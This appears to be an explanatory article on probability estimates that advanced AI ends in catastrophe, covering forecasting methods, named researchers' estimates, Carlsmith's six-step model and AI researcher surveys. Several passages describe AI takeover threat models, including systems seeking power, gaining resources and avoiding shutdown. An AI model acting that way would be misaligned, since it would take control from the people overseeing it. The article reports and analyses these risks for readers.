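# Bets and forecasts on whether advanced AI development ends well

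## What does it mean to give a probability that AI development ends well?

For some years, researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters have estimated the probability that advanced artificial intelligence ends in disaster for humanity. This estimate is usually called p(doom). The p stands for probability, and doom means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as irreversible loss of control to AI. Published estimates range from under 1% to over 99%. Some people have also bet money on their beliefs, either privately or on prediction markets, which are exchanges where contracts pay out if an event happens.

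The term "p(doom)" probably dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and in the risks of AI. It stayed in those circles until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. On 30 May, over 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). By July, AI experts were asking each other "What's your p(doom)?", half as a joke, according to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023). Most of the public heard of the idea later. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that drew over 110 million views, and his colleague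 Evan Hubinger backed him by putting the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed.

### A degree of belief

A probability of doom from AI, or p(doom), is a degree of belief. It expresses how strongly the speaker expects the event, given what they know. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer, notes that a person with a p(doom) of 20% is not claiming that doom has happened in a fifth of some set of past cases. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 20% forecasts by counting how many of those days had rain, but nobody can do the same for the end of humanity.

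Betting gives that idea some content. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes the event is 10% likely should regard $10 as a fair price, and should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. A bookmaker would call this 9 to 1 against. In general a probability p corresponds to odds of (1 − p) to p against, so 1% is 99 to 1, 5% is 19 to 1 and 50% is evens. Odds also show how far apart small percentages are. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, which is as big a move as going from 50% to 91%. (With a bet on extinction there is the further snag that no winner could collect.)

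The tickets also show why a person's probabilities for catastrophe and no catastrophe have to add up to 100%. Someone who gave 60% to each would pay $60 for each ticket, $120 in all, and collect $100 whatever happened. But people can meet this requirement and still disagree widely, with one giving catastrophe a 1% chance and another 90%.

Some people think these probabilities are bogus. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way to express the strength of a belief. The complaint has some merit, because a percentage can suggest a calculation that nobody has done. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Each estimate depends on the speaker's own view of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it do what people intend,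 and how well governments will cope. Describing the risk in words is worse, however, because "a serious risk" can mean 2% to one speaker and 40% to another, and the two may never find out that they disagree.

A bare percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Axios observes that people inside an AI laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a risk they would never accept from an aeroplane. Both readings are valid. A 10% estimate made in ignorance justifies the same bet as one based on long records, but it should change much more when new evidence comes in.

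People who give a P(doom) usually mean the chance that the bad outcome happens. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* notes that the phrase can sound like the probability that humanity is already doomed, whatever anyone does.

### Which outcome

"Doom" covers several outcomes, and a person can sensibly give each a very different probability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three:

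- **Human extinction:** every living member of the species has disappeared.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people survive, possibly in comfort, but have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to win it back.

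Extinction and disempowerment can overlap, but the arguments for them differ. An argument for extinction has to explain why people across the planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, as people and institutions gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. For this reason, *Taboo P(doom)* objects to discussing one's starting estimate for "doom" as though it were a single quantity.

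Forecasting studies often use another threshold, the global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. At today's population that means over 800 million deaths, but humanity could recover, so a global catastrophe need not be existential. Some existential catastrophes also fall outside this definition, such as disempowerment without bloodshed or a slow extinction through falling births. The choice of threshold can change the estimates considerably. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, cites a study in which specialists put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 3% and of AI catastrophe at 12%.

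The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, published an unusually careful set of estimates in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out line by line. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He gave a 20% chance of most people dying, made up of 11% for a takeover that kills most people and 9% for most people dying from other causes connected with AI, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance of humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, made up of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without one, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. He could therefore have truthfully answered 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome he was asked about. The breakdown also labels the 9% "extinction", though he had defined it as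 most people dying.

Other well-known estimates come without a definition of the outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" without saying what would count.

### The rest of the probability

It is tempting to subtract p(doom) from 100% and call the remainder the chance that AI turns out well. The remainder is only the chance that the named catastrophe does not happen, and a lot of futures fit that description. Suppose someone gives 10% to an existential catastrophe by 2100. With invented numbers, the other 90% might break down as follows:

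- 20% that progress stalls and nobody builds advanced AI by then
- 5% that AI causes a disaster on a global scale, from which humanity recovers
- 25% that advanced AI arrives and the result is mediocre, with stagnation or gains that reach few people
- 40% that advanced AI arrives and life becomes much better for most people

Someone who gives advanced AI a 40% chance of a good outcome could have the same p(doom) as someone who gives it an 85% chance. A low p(doom) may reflect confidence that people will handle a powerful technology well, or a suspicion that the technology will be less powerful than expected.

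The borders between outcomes are also blurry. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* rejects the idea that every future is either good or irreversibly ruined, and offers the case of a dictatorship in which AI keeps a single immortal person in power. That world is clearly going badly, but whether it can ever improve depends on one person's psychology. In *Slopworld 2035*, a story with an analysis attached, AI is dumber than people, but hype and greed lead them to hand over so much of society to it that society stagnates. The author counts this as humanity's disempowerment and destruction, though another reader might see parts of it as a setback lasting a few decades.

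Any forecast that AI development "ends well" therefore needs its own definition of "well" and its own probability. It also needs a date, since a world that is thriving in 2050 could still suffer a disaster in 2080.

### Deadlines and conditions

People often give a probability without saying what period it covers. Isaac King complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future. Hubinger's figure, by contrast, covers ten years.

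One way to compare forecasts with different deadlines is to convert each into a yearly risk. If the risk is a constant r per year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − r)¹⁰. For a 10% risk over the decade, this chance is 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut fails over long periods. A constant yearly risk of 1.05% produces a risk of about 65% over a century, whereas multiplying 1.05% by 100 gives an impossible 105%.

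Converting forecasts to annual rates can change how large a disagreement looks. A revised version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 an average probability of 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Spread over about 74 years, that 3% is roughly 0.04% a year. Hubinger's 10% is a little over three times the Metaculus figure for AI, but about 25 times as high when both are converted to annual rates.

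The constant rate is only a device for comparison, and few people would defend it as a description of the world. The danger is more likely to be small until somebody builds very capable systems, high for some years afterwards, and lower again if humanity survives. A person who expects such systems only in the 2060s can consistently put the risk at almost zero for the next decade and 10% for the century. Christiano dealt with this problem by counting his ten years from whenever people build powerful AI.

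His approach brings in conditions. A conditional forecast is a probability given that something else happens first. Take superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds it this century, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if they do, gets

0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9%.

A person who sees a 60% chance of superintelligence, and a 15% chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, sees a 9% chance of catastrophe through superintelligence. If the same person sees a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the 40% of cases without superintelligence, that adds 0.4 points, for a total of 9.4%. Two people who agree on all these estimates can still appear to disagree if one announces 15% and the other 9%. People with quite different views of the future can also announce the same number, because a 90% chance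 of superintelligence and a 10% chance of catastrophe given superintelligence also make 9%.

Headlines can easily omit the condition attached to a forecast. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer a large survey of AI researchers partly for this reason. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that some questions told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. His objection is a fair warning about repeating answers without their conditions, but it is too strong as a case against conditional questions, which are often the only way to find out where people disagree.

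A probability of doom also depends on what people do about the risk, but speakers seldom state their assumptions about it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that the omission encourages fatalism, as if p(doom) were a constant of nature. Suppose someone expects a 5% risk with effective global regulation and a 25% risk without it, and thinks each scenario equally likely. Their overall p(doom) is 15%, but they would most want a government to know how much difference they expect regulation to make, which that figure doesn't show.

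### Many answers, one number

Even one person may give two different probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the existential risk from AI at over 50% as his independent impression, and at 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. With a group, the choice of summary matters even more. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 19%.

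The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is about 19%, which is higher than four of the five answers. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the answers, is about 3.3%.

Each summary is sensitive to different people's answers. If the most worried person drops from 80% to 20%, the mean falls from 19% to about 7% and the median doesn't change. If the least worried person goes from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean barely changes but the geometric mean falls to 1.3%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The geometric means for doom and for avoiding doom also don't add up to 100%. For the original five answers, they are 3.3% and about 70%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting back to a probability avoids this problem and gives 4.5% for doom.

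No summary statistic is the true opinion of a group. The median is a fair guide to what a typical member thinks. The mean gives more weight to a worried minority, which may be sensible if that minority could be right, but it also lets one careless answer dominate.

To interpret any such number, a reader needs to know four things: which outcome it refers to, by when, conditional on what, and whose answers it summarises and how. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against comparing estimates directly because they differ in outcome, time frame and conditions. The table lists these four details for figures already mentioned.

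| | Hubinger, over 10% | Amodei, 25% | Metaculus, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome? | Human extinction | Things go "really, really badly" | Extinction or near-extinction through AI |
| By when? | Within ten years of 2026 | No date in the remark Axios quotes | 2100 |
| Conditional on what? | No stated condition | No stated condition | No stated condition |
| Whose answers, summarised how? | One person's | One person's | Platform users', as a mean |

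## What probabilities have prominent people given, and how did they reach them?

Most of the well-known estimates began as remarks in interviews, podcasts or posts on X. The table lists figures from eleven people, dated as closely as possible to their first appearance, with any outcome and deadline the speaker gave.

| Who | When | Probability | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
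| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20%, or over 50% before he allows for other people's views | Existential catastrophe | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | None |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None |
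| Roman Yampolskiy | June 2024 | 99.9% or more | Superintelligent AI destroys human civilisation | Within 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Undated | Over 95% | Human extinction | If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly ruined its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
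| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Irving | September 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None at first; in October, if anyone creates superintelligence |

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, are the furthest apart, at 0.01% and 99.9%. Those are odds of 9,999 to 1 against and 999 to 1 in favour, which differ by a factor of about ten million. They weren't answering quite the same question. Yampolskiy was talking about superintelligent AI over a century, a period his interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested when Yampolskiy asked for one. LeCun's figure accompanies a remark that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. But differences in wording don't explain a gap that large. Yampolskiy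 thinks controlling a superintelligence would take something like a perpetual motion machine for safety, while LeCun thinks engineers can build the controls in.

### Where the figures came from

Hinton doesn't claim much for his estimate. He told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. LeCun agrees, but Hinton's estimate still excludes both LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a range of 10–90% for an AI takeover, assuming that transformative AI arrived very soon. He said he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go outside that range.

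Some of the estimates also depend on one another. When Musk gave 10–20% at a conference in March 2024, he said that he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton's 10–20% takes into account the opinions of people who are less worried. Treating the two estimates as independent evidence therefore counts some of the same opinions twice.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told ABC News that his estimate was "around, like, 20 per cent" and explained some of his reasoning. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a chance of more than 50% that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those numbers gives more than 25%, so either he included another factor, such as the chance that humanity would fend off the attack, or his 20% was a rough intuitive figure. Both his estimate and Amodei's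 include deliberate misuse by people. In October 2023, Amodei combined that risk with the risk of a model going wrong to reach 10–25%. The 25% he gave Axios two years later was the top of his earlier range, so it is hard to tell whether he had become more worried.

Christiano's estimates are harder to compare, because the conditions attached to them changed along with the numbers. In May 2023 The Independent reduced his careful set of estimates to a headline about a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". In November 2026 he gave public lectures in Toronto, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) reproduce with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Wiblin summarizes the chance of an AI takeover as "something like a coin flip" if humanity built AI as fast and as easily as it could. Christiano hopes people will do better than that, but he thinks the risk stays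 exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, reports that Christiano declined to commit to a figure in the second lecture and told the audience that the danger was credible enough to prepare for whether they put it at 50%, 5% or 90%.

The 22% chance of takeover that Christiano gave in 2023 allowed for whatever precautions he expected people to take, while his coin-flip estimate assumes very few, so the two figures don't show that his estimate more than doubled. His statements in 2026 are better evidence that he has become more alarmed. In September, he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In a November interview, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to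 overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That is a forecast of what AI could do, not of the chance that it would actually overthrow the government.

Nanda and Irving gave their figures in filmed interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, put online in September 2026. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the project as an attempt by worried researchers to reach the public directly. Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called his 10% "ridiculously high". Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and now runs research at the non-profit Resolution, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss.

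Palisade had filmed 22 people and published 12 of the interviews when the Czech technology site SMARTmania covered them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people who know the technology well will state these views on camera and under their own names. They don't show how common the views are among AI researchers, which a survey would measure better. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to distrust her because a laboratory pays her salary. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls her remark the most honest answer to the suspicion that all this is marketing.

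A 50% estimate can reflect strong evidence on both sides that happens to balance, or the lack of a good argument either way. Irving's seems closer to the second. When he repeated the figure in October 2026, he tied it to the creation of superintelligence and presented it as a reflection of his own uncertainty. Tom Reed, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June, reports that Irving expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, which is where experience with today's models would help least.

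The probabilities these people give also depend heavily on the outcome in question. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* gives the views of an anonymous professor on the alignment team of a major laboratory, who puts human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and permanent disempowerment at 85%. If Palisade had filmed the professor answering a question about extinction, viewers would have heard the 25% figure.

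### One week in September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on 8 September 2026. In the sentence that spread most widely, which Fortune (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He was reporting what other people believe could happen, and he gave no probability.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts at length, along with one from a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years" and that senior employees tend to worry more. All three researchers gave a time frame within a day of each other, but only Hubinger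 gave a probability.

Journalists soon combined Hubinger's and Coxon's forecasts. The Irish Times reported a "whistleblower" forecast of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone before the next football World Cup, in 2030. This paired Hubinger's number with a date close to Coxon's, a claim nobody had made. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the 10% for "this decade" in the summary at the top but correctly gives it for the next ten years in the article itself. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite mistake and attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. The confusion is understandable, because "this decade" and "the next decade" sound alike and Hubinger had opened by saying that Coxon was right.

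CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, misreported Hubinger's estimate as under 10%, probably because somebody misread the ">" sign. Other outlets reprinted the story with the error. CBS News quoted him accurately in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Moving the deadline changes the forecast a good deal. The table converts an assumed total risk of 10% to a constant yearly rate for each deadline, counting from 8 September 2026.

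| 10% by | Years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| September 2036 (Hubinger's post) | 10 | 1.05% |
| End of 2030 | 4.3 | 2.4% |
| The 2030 World Cup | 3.75 | 2.8% |
| End of 2029 | 3.3 | 3.1% |

The table has two rows for the end of the decade because people disagree about whether a decade's last year ends in 9 or 0. On the World Cup version, the yearly risk is more than two and a half times what Hubinger's post implies. If that higher rate continued until September 2036, the total risk would reach about 25%. A constant risk that adds up to 10% over ten years would reach just under 4% by the World Cup.

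Hubinger almost certainly doesn't believe in a constant risk. In a follow-up post quoted by NDTV, he said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The share of his 10% that falls before 2030 could be large or close to zero, depending on how soon he expects that to happen. He didn't say in the post, so his probability for 2030 can't be worked out from it. He also wrote "more than 10%", so 10% is a minimum. Financial Express noted that Hubinger was giving a personal view and that Anthropic has no official forecast of 10%.

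Critics suspected a sales pitch, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is decent evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right, since sincere people in the table disagree by a factor of ten million.

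Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses coloured by what people want. In the book, she argues that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". She has a point about forecasts given without reasoning, but those with reasoning deserve a closer look because a critic can say which part is wrong.

### A number in six steps

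Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known worked estimate in April 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asked how likely it is that AI systems with goals of their own take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

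Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
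| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

The third step depends most on philosophical argument. A system with almost any long-term objective has a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, and to avoid being switched off, because these would help it reach that objective. Developers can train a system to behave well in the situations they test, but they can't easily check what it would do when it has a real chance to gain power. Carlsmith still gave this step only 40%, since developers might solve the problem or settle for systems with narrower aims. He also gave the fifth step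 40%, because people would presumably notice a trillion dollars of damage and fight back.

All six numbers are judgements, much like Hinton's, rather than results of a formula. Splitting one judgement into six doesn't turn it into a measurement, but it does show a sceptic where to object. Someone who finds the whole scenario far-fetched has to say which step's probability is too high, and by how much.

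The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The next table varies steps 3 and 5 and keeps Carlsmith's estimates for the rest.

| | Step 5 at 10% | Step 5 at 40% | Step 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 3 at 10%** | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| **Step 3 at 40%** | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| **Step 3 at 80%** | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

The highest result is 64 times the lowest, and reasonable people hold every one of these values. Even raising each of the first five probabilities by a fifth, for example from 40% to 48%, more than doubles the product, from 5.1% to 12.8%.

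In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. If he kept the same six steps, faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase. Even if the first two steps were certain, the other four would give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, which is 9.9%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of those four.

After raising his own estimate from 5% to a little over 10%, Carlsmith argued in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023) that people who expect to become more frightened as AI improves should already be more frightened. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone at 5% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. Carlsmith's increase is unremarkable by this test. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety,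 went from about 20% to over 80% in two years. At 20%, he should have seen at most a one in four chance of such a rise.

### One in ten, in a single judgement

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at one in ten. This was the largest single risk in his total of one in six for all causes.

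Ord reached his figure of one in ten by judgment rather than calculation, and he warned that it could easily be three times too high or too low. He started from the view of experts as a group, who gave about a one in two chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century. Ord thought that nobody should be shocked if such systems, once they existed, ended up inheriting the future in place of humanity. One in ten overall implies about one in five if they arrive. His figure also assumes that humanity responds to the danger as it grows, and he would have given a higher one otherwise.

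Ord's figure is twice Carlsmith's original one, but it covers about twice as long. At a constant rate, 10% over a hundred years is 0.105% a year, and 5.1% over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 is 0.108%. The two methods gave almost the same answer, but the estimates were not fully independent, since the two philosophers moved in the same circles and had read many of the same arguments, and Carlsmith could see Ord's number before he wrote down his own. Carlsmith's revised figure implies at least 0.22% a year.

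### Does multiplying steps push the answer down?

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for two decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, thinks the method behind estimates like Carlsmith's makes them too low. In 2016 he named the problem the "multiple stage fallacy". A forecaster lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a moderate-sounding probability, and multiplies them. With enough stages, the product is so small that almost any outcome looks impossible.

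Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One success doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but Yudkowsky found faults in the method that didn't depend on the outcome.

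One fault is a failure to update along the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 20% chance of being a strong one, who passes each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, who passes each stage 40% of the time. His chance at any single stage, seen from the start, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is 50%. His chance of passing all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11.

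That is 11%, seven times what the forecaster gets by multiplying six 50% probabilities together. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably strong, so 50% is much too low an estimate of their chance of passing the fifth.

Yudkowsky also noticed that people dislike giving a stage a probability of 97% or 99%, even when it is close to certain, and that a list of stages usually leaves out other ways to reach the same end. Carlsmith's six steps leave out a great deal, including a war fought with AI weapons and a dictator who uses obedient AI to stay in power forever.

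Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and later his co-author, argued in 2022 that survival requires a long series of things to go right, so catastrophe can happen without a long series of failures. He said that world conditions have to allow somebody enough time and a workable plan, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the organisation that ends up with the technology has to be run well enough to use the solution. If each has a moderate 60% chance, the chance of all three is 0.6³, or about 22%, which leaves a 78% chance of catastrophe.

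The same cautious habit therefore produces optimism or pessimism depending on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Carlsmith accepted that long chains of premises can mislead, but argued that the fault lies in careless probabilities, which a careful person can avoid. Each of his figures is conditional on the earlier steps, so it is meant to include the updating that Silver's method lacked, and he gave 95% where he thought a step nearly certain. The format also allows pessimistic results. Carlsmith invited reviewers to fill in the same six steps, and the products of their probabilities ranged from far below 1% to over 75%, with the highest from Soares.

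So the six steps don't force a low answer, though they may still bias people towards one. A forecaster can test for this by estimating the chances of both catastrophe and survival step by step. Given Carlsmith's first two steps, his other four put the chance of catastrophe at 9.9%. Adding the 22% chance of survival in the same circumstances gives only 32%, when the two should total 100%. Anyone who accepts both figures must therefore have set some of the steps' probabilities too low or included steps that aren't necessary.

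That last complaint can be made against Soares's list, because his three requirements are necessary only if failing any one of them is fatal. A company that misunderstands its own AI might get a product that works badly, take it off the market and try again. Soares replies in effect that a superintelligence wouldn't allow a second try. Carlsmith's fifth step also concerns second chances, and he gives people a 60% chance of stopping systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Readers will find the remaining 40% too high if they think humanity would get several chances to correct its mistakes, and much too low if they think it would get only one.

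## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

The main source on what AI researchers in general expect is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%.

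The team collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. (The website calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though AI Impacts' own 2023 round was much larger.)

### Who AI Impacts asks, and how

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 the team has covered five conferences and a journal. For the 2023 survey, it found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and offered each of them $50, after a pilot showed that payment brought in more replies. It received 2,778 responses, or 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

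The 2024 round had a lower response rate. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 19,874 invitations produced 2,052 responses, or 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

Most respondents see only part of the questionnaire. Software randomly chooses which questions each person gets, and often which of several wordings. This keeps the survey short and allows a fair test of how wording affects answers. If two randomly chosen groups see different wordings and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

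The table shows the main survey series. In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last two columns show answers to the most general question about extinction or disempowerment, which AI Impacts introduced in 2022.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
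| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2042 date comes from averaging the respondents' forecasts. Each respondent matches three probabilities with three dates, for example a 10% chance in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in fifty. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves, and the average reaches 50% in 2042. In 2016 the 50% point was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away.

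The doubling of the median risk overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Across all the wordings of the extinction question, roughly 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024, which was enough to raise the median to 10%. The mean, which rose by about two percentage points, is a better guide to the change.

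### Three ways to ask about extinction

Each respondent gets one of three questions about extinction. The general one asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. Another replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years". These were the answers in 2023:

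| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The researchers' mean answer to the control question was 3.2 points higher than their mean answer to the broader question without a deadline. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could ruin humanity (deliberate misuse is another), so it can't be more likely than ruin from AI advances overall. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

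The 100-year deadline made little difference. Either most of these researchers think any catastrophe would come within a century, or they didn't pay much attention to the deadline.

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, but news reports often mention only extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace says she doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes.

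### How good or bad would HLMI be?

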